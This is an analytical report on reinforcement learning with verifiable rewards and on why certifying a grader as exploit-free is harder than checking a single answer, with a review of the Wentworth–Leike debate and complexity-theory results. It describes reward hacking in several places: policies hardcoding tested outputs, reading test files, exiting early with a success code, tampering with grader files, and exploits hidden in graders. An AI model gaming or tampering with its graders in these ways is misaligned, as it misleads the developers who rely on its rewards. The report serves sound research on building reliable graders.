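# Why guaranteeing that a grader has no exploits is harder than checking one answer

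## Checking one answer and guaranteeing a grader

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a machine can grade. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader accepts or rejects the attempt, and a training algorithm makes accepted attempts more likely. A training run submits a great many answers to the same grader and rewards any that it accepts, so a developer needs a grader that cannot accept a wrong answer. This requirement is stronger than the one behind a common argument for trusting RLVR, that checking an answer is easier than finding one, because that argument only covers one answer at a time.

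The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of training open language models. Its training set held roughly 30,000 prompts from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that a short program can test. For the mathematics problems, a program extracted the final answer from the model's response, compared it with the known solution, and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists graders for other domains: unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic, database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games. It describes the method's key advantage as not relying on a learned, fallible reward model, and identifies one remaining way for training to fail, in which the model finds solutions that pass without being correct.

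According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. DeepSeek-R1 used an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one task, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted answers score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers that of the rest. An answer that the grader accepts by mistake gets the same score as one in its group that deserved to pass.

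Papers use some terms loosely, so they are defined here. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier or a checker, is the procedure that accepts or rejects a submitted answer. An *answer* is whatever the model submits, which may be a number, a program, a formal proof or a sequence of actions on a computer. An *environment* consists of a task, the tools and files that the model can act on, and the grader, which turns the result into reward. The *policy* is the model in training, which produces different answers with different probabilities. An answer is *correct* when it meets what the task's author meant, whether or not the grader accepts it. The author may also have written a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as correct, which may differ from what the author meant.

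A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. An *exploit* is a false positive that a model can produce on purpose or learn to produce. A grader is *exploit-free* when it accepts no wrong answers; logicians call such a procedure sound. This is stricter than having no exploits, since a false positive that no model would ever produce still disqualifies the grader. A *certificate* is independently checkable evidence that a grader is exploit-free, such as a proof.

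In an audit of training environments, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) flags a task whose grader allows false positives. The task asks for a C program that processes old log files, calls a filter script in a prescribed way, and uses a particular system facility to watch a directory for new files. The grader checks for a running process named *archiver*, for output files, and for the right totals before and after a new file arrives. A program written in any language and using any method passes if it has that name and produces those totals.

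A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split the accepted answers to a task into correct ones and "hacks", and they point out that the training objective depends only on their combined probability. A policy that answers correctly 60% of the time therefore gets the same average reward as one that answers correctly 10% of the time and submits hacks 50% of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about diversity among answers, instead defines the correct answers as the accepted ones. This simplification is fair for the paper's purpose, but it makes every grader exploit-free by definition.

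### The two claims

Suppose a grader has just accepted an answer. There are two things one might want to establish:

- **The single-answer claim:** this answer is correct.
- **The guarantee:** for every answer, if the grader accepts it, it is correct.

Write $V(a)=1$ when the grader accepts answer $a$, and $C(a)=1$ when $a$ is correct. The single-answer claim is $C(a)=1$ for one particular $a$. The guarantee is

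$$\forall a:\; V(a)=1 \Rightarrow C(a)=1.$$

If a grader is guaranteed to have no exploits, any answer it accepts is correct. Finding that individual accepted answers are correct does not prove this guarantee. Even if a thousand accepted answers all turn out to be correct, the next one may be wrong, and a single accepted wrong answer refutes the guarantee.

A program is correct when it gives the right output on every input, so even a claim about a single program can range over an enormous set. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) write a test suite as a rule that accepts a program if its output equals the expected output on all the listed tests. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A failed test is concrete evidence of a fault, while a pass shows only that the program gave the expected output on the listed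 tests. A guarantee that the grader has no exploits must cover every possible answer and, for each one, every input.

### An example small enough to count

One example is the task of writing a function that returns the larger of two digits from 0 to 9. There are 100 possible inputs. A function assigns one of 10 digits to each input, so there are $10^{100}$ possible functions, and exactly one of them is correct.

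A grader with five tests checks five cells and allows any digit in the other 95, so it accepts $10^{95}$ tables. With 99 tests, it still accepts ten tables, the correct one and nine with a wrong digit in the untested cell.

| Tests the grader runs | Tables it accepts | Wrong tables it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{100}-1$ |
| 5 | $10^{95}$ | $10^{95}-1$ |
| 99 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

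Suppose the five tests use the inputs (3, 7), (2, 9), (0, 4), (5, 5) and (1, 8). A function that always returns the second digit passes all of them, but it is wrong on the 45 inputs where the first digit is larger. Anyone who looks at this function will quickly see the fault, or find it with one more test such as (7, 3). To establish that the grader accepts no wrong answers by checking each accepted answer in this way, someone would have to check $10^{95}$ of them.

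It isn't necessary to examine every possible answer. The second-digit function is enough to show that the five-test grader has a false positive. The 100-test grader has none, because any table whose 100 entries all match the correct table is the correct table. This argument covers all $10^{100}$ possible answers without examining any of them, so a large number of possible answers does not by itself make the guarantee hard to prove. The proof is easy here because the grader checks everything that correctness depends on.

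The example also shows why an error rate is a poor substitute for the guarantee. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability that the grader accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. For wrong tables picked at random, the five-test grader's rate is about 1 in 100,000. Xu and colleagues instead measure the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the grader accepted it. For tables picked at random, that probability is almost exactly 1, since all but one of the accepted tables are wrong. And if the policy always returns the second digit, the grader accepts every wrong answer it receives. The grader is the same in each case, but its error rate depends on where the answers come from. In training they come from the policy, which changes as it learns.

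Nearly all of the $10^{95}$ tables are random-looking fillings that no model would write, so they hardly matter for training. But a model might write "return the second digit", or a function that stores the five tested results and returns 0 everywhere else. Gupta and Joshi reserve the word "exploitable" for errors like these, which a policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them.

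Drawing a few tests at random after the model has submitted its function catches some exploits but doesn't guarantee catching all of them. With five distinct random tests, the second-digit function passes only about 5% of the time, but a table with a single wrong cell still passes 95% of the time, and a guarantee has to cover this worst case. Soundness is also a worst-case guarantee in the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a checker over several rounds of questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) requires the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most $q^T$ after $T$ rounds, for some $q$ below 1. In the digit task, one random test per round gives $q = 0.99$, so it takes 459 rounds to push the worst case below 1%. Running all 100 tests takes less computation and gives a certain result.

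If the inputs are two 64-bit integers, the standard whole numbers on a modern processor, instead of digits, running every test is no longer feasible. There are $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and a billion machines each running a billion tests a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Any test suite that someone can run therefore accepts some wrong functions. For instance, a function could be right everywhere except on a single untested pair, which random tests would almost never hit. To rule out such functions, a grader has to work from the text of the program or require a proof along with it.

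### When the answer can act

The counting so far is valid only if the answer affects the world solely through its outputs. That is true of a table, but a program can do other things. It can count its own calls, return the right digit for the first 100 and return 0 from then on, and the 100-test grader will accept it. It can also read the file that holds the tests, or end the test run early with the exit code that means success. So the short proof above holds for tables but fails for programs that have memory and access to files. To restore it, the environment's builder has to make programs behave like tables, say by starting each call in a fresh process that can reach nothing else.

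*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers run this kind of training and covers the two dangers under separate headings. "Specification adequacy" is about whether the acceptance conditions capture the task. "Verifier integrity" is about whether the policy can interfere with the mechanism that applies those conditions, by altering tests, replacing the checking code or getting information through a channel the builder did not intend. A grader can fail on integrity even if its acceptance conditions are perfect.

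The difference matters most for agents, meaning models that work through a task by issuing commands one after another. Here the answer is the whole run. Write $\tau$ for the sequence of actions and $V_\tau$ for the grader as it stands once those actions are over. The guarantee becomes

$$\forall \tau:\; V_\tau(\tau)=1 \Rightarrow C(\tau)=1,$$

and the subscript is there because an agent with write access to the grader's files can change what will grade it. The range of "every" also grows quickly. An agent that picks one of 20 commands at each of 30 steps has about $10^{39}$ possible runs, more than there are pairs of 64-bit integers, and real agents can type any command they like.

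What such a grader can catch depends on what it receives. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates graders for agent tasks, distinguishes the initial state of the environment, the sequence of messages and tool calls, and the final state. Each benchmark determines which of these the grader gets. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that in software repair the grader usually gets only the final state. It applies the agent's patch to the code and runs the tests, so it can't distinguish an agent that debugged the program from one that fetched the original fix from the internet. The patch may be good in both cases, but if the task's author meant the agent to do the repair itself, the run that fetched the fix should be graded as wrong.

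An agent can also do everything a task asks and then do something extra. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must send payment requests to the coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the grader passed the run. The grader matches each new request to an expected share by recipient and never counts the requests, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original. Isolating the grader from the agent would not have helped, because sending a duplicate request does not involve tampering with the grader. Abrich separates the postcondition (the requested change happened) from the frame condition (nothing else changed). The frame condition is itself a "for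 every" claim, covering all the stored data that the task does not mention.

Builders of environments check their graders before use, but only against a handful of cases. *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that assembles environments automatically, gives each grader two sets of assertions, one for what the agent must write and one for what it must leave untouched. It admits an environment only if the required changes are absent at the start, the reference solution satisfies every assertion, and each assertion fails in at least one situation. The Qwen Team requires the graders for its software tasks to fail the code before the fix and pass it afterwards. These checks catch broken graders, but they cover only particular states, so a grader can pass them all and still accept an exploit that nobody thought to try.

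### Rejecting correct answers

A grader with no exploits can still be bad. One that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer, but it is useless for training because it never gives a reward. Milder cases are common. Gupta and Joshi note that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a grader that compares strings of characters may treat them as different. In the digit task, a grader could run all 100 tests and still reject a function for returning "7.0" instead of "7".

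Such a grader lacks completeness, which means accepting every correct answer. Completeness and soundness are logically independent. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the parallel point about sets of solutions. If the solutions of an equation are 0 and 2 and a system reports only 2, everything it reported is right, but substituting 2 back into the equation won't reveal that 0 is missing.

Theoretical work often sets false negatives aside. Moya and colleagues assume there are none, to study the effect of accepted errors alone. Xu and colleagues treat test suites as having none by construction, because the tests check only conditions that any correct program must meet, but they warn that a language model acting as grader has no such protection and may reject valid work. In training, a false negative withholds reward from a good answer, while an exploit rewards a bad one, and the argument from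 easy checking has to rule out the exploit.

People disagree about whether the ease of checking single answers helps to guarantee that a grader has no exploits. Some start from cases such as sudoku, which *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes as slow to solve and trivial to check, and expect grading to remain easier than solving as models improve. Others think a guarantee over all answers is a harder kind of problem than checking any one of them, and the Qwen Team accordingly calls a perfect grader an unrealistic target. A third group thinks developers can prove some graders sound before training starts, much as Firsov and Livshits, in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, want cryptographers to prove that the programs that check cryptographic proofs are correct.

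## The view that grading stays easier than solving

A sudoku is the simplest example for this view. Checking a completed one means looking for repeated digits in 27 groups of nine cells (the rows, columns and boxes) and confirming that the printed digits have not changed. That takes a few minutes, while solving the puzzle may take an hour of trial and error. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example, recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference. Cook then applies the point to generative AI, where easy checking would make an unreliable generator acceptable.

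Both tasks have exploit-free graders, though the factoring one needs some care. A grader that only multiplies the two submitted numbers and compares the result with the product $N$ would accept 1 and $N$, or −1 and −$N$. If it also requires whole numbers greater than 1, only the two primes pass, because every number has just one factorisation into primes. Someone checking a single submitted pair by eye would notice the 1 at once, but whoever writes the grader has to think of it beforehand.

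### What the theory of NP supports

Complexity theory formalizes the intuition that grading is easier than solving. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if there is a fast checking procedure that accepts some short piece of evidence when the true answer is yes and accepts nothing when it is no. For the question "does this sudoku grid have a solution?", with grids of any size, the evidence is a completed grid. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, though nobody has proved it.

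The second property is the guarantee from the previous section, since it covers every piece of evidence anyone could submit. So every problem in NP has an exploit-free grader by definition. If P and NP differ, some problems with a fast exploit-free grader have no fast solver. This doesn't establish which tasks have such a grader, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects on this ground in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*.

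A commenter under Wentworth's post argues that for any fixed yes-or-no question, including those outside NP, checking need never be harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the question itself. This is a theorem, but it only helps a developer who already has a solver they trust, and people often train a model on a task because they lack one.

### Wei's verifier's law

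The AI researcher Jason Wei turns the asymmetry into a prediction about training. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
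2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei's evidence is that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. He adds that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to grade, so they can't show how much worse training does on such tasks.

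His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. A grader can test all 55 pairs for overlap, confirm that each small hexagon lies inside the large one, and measure the large one. If its arithmetic is exact, no invalid packing passes.

Of the five conditions, only close tracking of quality bears on wrong answers that pass. This condition is about a correlation, which depends on the answers the policy gives, as the error rates do in the digit task. Fast, parallel checking speeds up learning, as Wei says, but it also lets the policy try more answers against the same fault. Wei starts from the claim that virtually anything measurable can be optimised, and this applies to a flawed measurement too.

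Wei's most useful point for RLVR is that work done in advance can make answers easier to check than to produce. Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key. Reading someone's code is tedious, but the programming-exercise site Leetcode runs prepared tests on each submission. Ten hours of preparation spread over a million submitted answers comes to 0.036 seconds each. A correct answer key also guarantees that the grader has no exploits, because a grader that accepts only the listed answer rejects all others. Wei asks only that tests have "ample coverage", which doesn't guarantee this. For a request such as "Name a Dutch soccer player", he notes that a list of famous players would help but that many answers would still take work to check. A grader that relied on the list alone would reject correct but obscure names.

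Wei also lists cases where checking is as hard as solving, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Verifying someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to state but years to test.

The addition example shows that grading doesn't have to take less work than solving. The grader can redo the sum and compare, and it will never accept a wrong total. For the diet claim, no grader could deliver a reliable verdict within a training run, so a developer would have to reward something quicker to measure.

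### Leike's argument from evaluation

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea that grading is easier than solving to work that no program can grade. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed having AI systems do most alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, while humans concentrate on evaluating it. The plan relies on recursive reward modelling, in which developers train a model to help people evaluate answers, use the improved evaluations to train models on harder tasks, and repeat. If evaluation is easier than generation, a human with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI that generates the answers. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that a person who becomes the evaluator takes on the easier job.

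His examples come from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend far less effort judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it. He treats academic research as the hardest case and cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours. The committees still agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

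That figure is weaker than it looks because, if the conference accepts about one paper in four, two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is correct, since both committees can miss the same error. The experiment supports Leike's claim that a short review gives real information about a paper, but it doesn't measure how many flawed papers reviewers accept.

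Leike himself names tasks that are easier to do than to grade. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a given signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When Leike repeated the signature example to an audience in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone pointed out that the opposite is true of digital signatures, which anyone can verify but which are very hard to forge without the secret key. People designed digital signatures to be easy to check, and a developer can sometimes design a task to be easy to check too.

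Two of the caveats in the 2022 essay apply to graders. Inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Leike also doubts that evaluation stays much easier when the evaluator can't run the code. If a program might attack the machine that runs it, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

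Leike would discard answers that nobody can evaluate. Suppose a model writes code that relies on a certain number being prime but can offer no evidence that it is. The assistant points out the missing evidence, and the developers throw the code away, whether or not the number is prime. Leike accepts that this sometimes means running much less efficient code or leaving the task to humans. In this report's terms, he accepts false negatives to avoid false positives.

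Leike's later statements are narrower. In 2023 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment overall but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite a research effort that took up much of 2025. He notes that people can still read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to resemble improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He still expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, because it falls within their own expertise.

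### Sending unclear answers back

None of this answers the objection that a grader must work for every answer. The fullest reply is in the comments under Wentworth's post. His example is that anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. One commenter, the main defender of the asymmetry in that discussion, compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone can easily make a pile of 12 inches. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the person who asked can say "could you make it taller?" Similarly, the grader can say "try again" to someone who submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one.

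For a grader, this means rejecting whatever it can't clearly confirm. This works for the halting task, where a grader can run each program for a million steps and accept only those that have stopped by then. It accepts no wrong answers, and although it rejects programs that stop later, a model can still earn the reward with one that stops in time. Another commenter describes a similar restriction on websites. Many let users write in a simple formatting language because it is too hard to check that arbitrary web code is harmless.

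The rule is harder to apply when the requirement is that something never happens, since no finite run can confirm that a program will run forever or that it contains no security hole. The defender answers that the grader should accept only programs that obviously have the required property. Wentworth replies that borderline cases are not the main danger, because an adversary looks for answers that fool both the grader and the person behind it, and those answers will seem clear enough to accept. Training that rewards whatever passes can create similar pressure without any intent to deceive.

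### Delegating the search for flaws

Wentworth also argues that everyday checking looks easy because people don't need to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant death. The defender responds that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation only requires "a meaningful probability of being caught". That may be enough to deter a person who fears punishment, but a policy in training may face no penalty beyond a missing reward. If it solves a hard task honestly 2% of the time and the grader catches a particular exploit 90% of the time, the exploit still earns the reward on 10% of attempts, five times as often as honest work.

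The defender's stronger argument is that developers can have AI systems search for flaws, so people only need to judge the reports. Checking software is hard largely because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the checker has to search everywhere. Once someone has found the flaw, however, confirming it is usually easy. For the five-test grader, a report could consist of the second-digit function and the input (7, 3), and anyone could confirm it by running the function on that input.

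Wentworth doubts that correct reports are always easy to confirm. He considers jury trials very unreliable and takes this as a sign that ordinary people often can't verify a flaw in an argument even after a lawyer has pointed it out. Another commenter objects that juries may also go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them. The defender had asked for an example of software whose vulnerability is hard to confirm, and Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed. Not having seen any is therefore at most very weak evidence that they are rare.

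The defender's last answer is that the question can be tested. People can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. The defender had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is good evidence about the flaws that the contest brought to light, but it is less useful for research or essays, where there is often no attack to run.

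Even if every correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm, a lack of reports is consistent with any number of undiscovered flaws. Another commenter raised this problem after the defender had left the discussion, objecting that an AI that reports problems helps people fix them but doesn't tell them when none are left. People would need a reason to trust the AI when it says that everything is fine, and the commenter argued that this claim is as hard to verify as before.

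If the finder's catch rate is known, the absence of a report can still be evidence that a program has no flaw. Suppose half of all submitted programs contain a flaw. If the finder reports 90% of the flawed ones, an unreported program still has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If it reports only 10% of them, the chance is about 47%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting flaws, and Leike describes a similar method of deliberately making some answers better or worse to see how well evaluators notice. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of flaws that researchers know how to plant, and Wentworth's point about unnoticed cases applies to the rest.

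In a 2022 essay, Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws with model-written critiques than without them. This shows that the critiques are useful, but not how many flaws remained. He and his colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model could recognise flaws it didn't report. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models grew larger, which worried Leike. The comparison also can't detect flaws that the model fails to recognise.

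### Easier than solving, or easy enough

Wentworth later attributed the slogan "verification is easier than generation" to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to delegate much of alignment research to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Christiano's underlying view is the stronger claim that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks most goods in his house have faults that he didn't notice when he bought them. For instance, an awkward arrangement of chair, desk and screen can cause neck pain much later.

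Several commenters reject this account of Christiano's view. One says the claim was only comparative, so a refrigerator's hidden faults don't matter unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair defence of delegation, where the alternative is doing the work yourself. But a training grader has to meet an absolute standard, because an answer with an unnoticed fault is rewarded however hard the task would have been for the developer. Wentworth replies that he doesn't think every important property is hard to verify. A single property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify is enough to block delegation.

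## The view that a guarantee over all answers is a harder kind of problem

Wentworth thinks checking becomes hard when it has to work for every possible input, especially when an adversary chooses the inputs, and that the pile of sand misses this. His halting example is one such case, since no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. A grader is in a similar position because it has to work on whatever answers it receives.

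A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post about Christiano pointed out that programmers can stay within the part of a language they understand well, while code reviewers have to deal with whatever they are given. Wentworth suspects that people overlook this difference in everyday life because they choose problems that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to outsource.

In the discussion of the halting example, a commenter suggested separating two claims that others had conflated. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that finding a flaw is harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out. Both can be true, but the case for delegating the search for flaws depends only on the second. The first applies to guaranteeing that a grader has no exploits, because the guarantee must cover all inputs.

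### A grader that is easy to run and hard to certify

A small example shows how large the gap can be. The only correct answer to a task is the string 000, so both solving the task and checking an answer are trivial. The grader accepts 000, but it also has an unnecessary second rule based on a fixed logical formula $F$ with two variables, $a$ and $b$, each of which can be 1 (true) or 0 (false). This rule accepts any three-bit string that ends in 1 and whose first two bits, read as $a$ and $b$, satisfy $F$, meaning that they make it true.

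Suppose $F$ is "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$) and ($a$ or not $b$)". Only $a=b=1$ satisfies all three parts, so the grader accepts the wrong answer 111. If we add a fourth part, "(not $a$ or not $b$)", then no values satisfy $F$ and the grader accepts only 000. In general, each solution of $F$ gives one wrong answer that the grader accepts, so the grader is exploit-free exactly when $F$ has no solution.

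With two variables there are four combinations to try. With 300 variables (and a string of 301 zeros as the correct answer) there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The grader still runs instantly, because it only plugs one combination into the formula. Solving the task and checking a single answer are as easy as before, but certifying the grader now means showing that no combination satisfies the formula.

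In complexity theory, NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a yes has short evidence that is quick to check, and coNP contains those for which a no has such evidence. "Is this grader exploit-free?" belongs to coNP whenever correct answers are easy to recognise, because a single exploit proves that the answer is no. Anyone can check that the grader accepts the exploit and that the exploit is wrong. Nobody knows a kind of short evidence for a yes that works for every grader.

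A question is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and a fast program can translate every other question in coNP into it. The standard example is "Does this formula have no solution?" The construction turns any formula into a grader, so certifying graders is coNP-complete too. A fast method that worked for every grader would therefore make P equal to NP. If every exploit-free grader had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, even if the certificates were slow to find. Most complexity theorists believe that neither equality holds, though nobody has proved it.

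The construction also lets an adversary hide an exploit in a grader. A commenter on the halting example described a similar puzzle, whose maker picks a secret path through a maze of numbers and publishes only its hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. In the grader, the second rule could accept any string that ends in 1 and whose other 128 bits hash to a particular 256-bit value. An adversary who chooses the 128 bits first and writes their hash into the grader knows an exploit. If the 256-bit value is chosen at random instead, the grader almost certainly has no exploit, because only a tiny fraction of the possible values are the hash of any 128-bit string.

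If the hash function is good, a reviewer can't tell these two graders apart except by trying inputs. There are $2^{128}$ possible inputs, the number of pairs of 64-bit integers. The reviewer would still ask what the second rule is for.

### When correctness needs a witness

In the zeros task, an exploit is plainly wrong once someone finds it, but that isn't true of every task. Suppose the task is to write a sudoku puzzle that has a solution. A puzzle is correct if it can be completed, and theorists call the completed grid a witness. A weak grader might only check that the printed digits don't repeat in any row, column or box. It would accept a puzzle whose top row reads 1 to 8 followed by an empty cell, with a 9 printed further down the last column. That puzzle has no solution, because the empty cell has to be a 9 and its column already has one.

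That puzzle is easy to expose, but on large grids it can be very hard to show that an accepted puzzle has no solution. The guarantee now has two layers. Writing $R(a,w)=1$ when $w$ is a valid witness for answer $a$, it becomes

$$\forall a:\; V(a)=1 \Rightarrow \exists w:\; R(a,w)=1.$$

Questions of the form "for every … there is some …", with a fast check at the end, make up a class called $\Pi_2$ (pi-two), which contains both NP and coNP. Certifying that a grader has no exploits is at least as hard as any problem in this class, because any statement of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ with property $\varphi(x,y)$" can be turned into a question about a grader. The task is to submit an $x$ that has such a $y$, and the grader accepts every $x$. This grader has no exploits exactly when the statement is true. Theorists believe that $\Pi_2$ is harder than coNP, but this is also unproven.

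A designer can often remove the extra layer by asking for the witness. If the model has to submit a completed grid along with its puzzle, the grader can check the grid directly. Several commenters objected to the halting example on these grounds. They thought "verification" should mean checking a proof that the program halts, and nobody had submitted one.

For programming tasks, guaranteeing that a grader has no exploits can be in the same complexity class as checking one answer. Suppose the answer is a function on pairs of 64-bit integers that must finish within a time limit. Checking that one function is correct means checking it on every input, which is a coNP question. The guarantee covers every function and every input, but this is a single "for every" over pairs of a function and an input, so it is also a coNP question.

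| Task | Checking one answer in full | Certifying a grader, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Write a string of zeros | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Write a puzzle that has a solution, without submitting the solution | NP-complete | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Write a function, with a time limit, that is right on every input | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

So for the zeros and puzzle tasks, the guarantee is a harder kind of problem than checking one answer. For code, the guarantee covers far more cases, but thoroughly checking one program is already the same kind of problem. Checking a program feels easy because people settle for running some tests.

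### Rice's theorem

If programs have no time limit, some of these questions become impossible to answer in general. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to correctness on a task because some programs are correct and others are not.

No procedure can correctly judge every submission to the digit task. Given any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$, ignores the result, and then returns the larger of its two input digits. $Q$ is correct if $P$ halts and never returns anything if $P$ runs forever. A procedure that could judge every submission could therefore decide which programs halt, and no procedure can do that. The task has only 100 inputs, so the difficulty comes entirely from unlimited running time.

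Rice's theorem gives only limited support to the Qwen Team's view that a perfect grader is unrealistic. It makes checking even one arbitrary program undecidable, so it can't show that a guarantee over all answers is harder than a single check. It also doesn't rule out graders without exploits. A grader that gives each of the 100 inputs one second and rejects anything slower accepts no wrong program, though it also rejects correct programs that are slow. The theorem does exclude a grader that always reaches a verdict, accepts every correct program and accepts nothing else.

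Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to AI systems that propose changes to their own code, where an automatic grader decides whether each change is an improvement. They count a program as good if it halts on a fixed input and outputs 1. Then they build a program that runs the grader on itself, outputting 0 if the grader accepts it and 1 if the grader rejects it. The grader has therefore either accepted a bad program or rejected a good one. The program must be able to refer to its own code, and a classical result by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.

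Adding randomness to the grader doesn't help if it always finishes and errs at most a third of the time. A slower program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, and that program would be a deterministic grader of the kind the theorem rules out. Keeping the grader secret makes the troublesome program harder to build, but the program still exists, and Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker.

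A time limit breaks the argument. If the grader runs each candidate for up to $T$ steps, judging a candidate takes more than $T$ steps, so a candidate that runs the grader on itself runs out of time. A grader can then accept exactly the programs that succeed within $T$ steps, and both guarantees hold again for this bounded score.

The bounded score can still rise while the programs solve fewer tasks. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs, each replacing the one before. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to finish in time, so its bounded score is 0. Each replacement solves one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. After five replacements, the bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks solved, given enough time, has fallen from 10 to 5. Every result that counted towards the bounded score was correct. The loss went unnoticed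 because the grader had been rejecting correct but slow work from the start.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a standard for rewards that rules out this kind of loss. They compare the reward used in training with a true reward that measures what the designer wants. For a grader, the training reward $J_V(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the probability that the grader accepts its answer, and the true reward $J_C(\pi)$ is the probability that its answer is correct. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

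$$J_V(\pi) < J_V(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_C(\pi) > J_C(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and no increase in training reward can ever come with a fall in true reward.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the training reward and the owner's reward form an unhackable pair, as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms. If the training reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more of it than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

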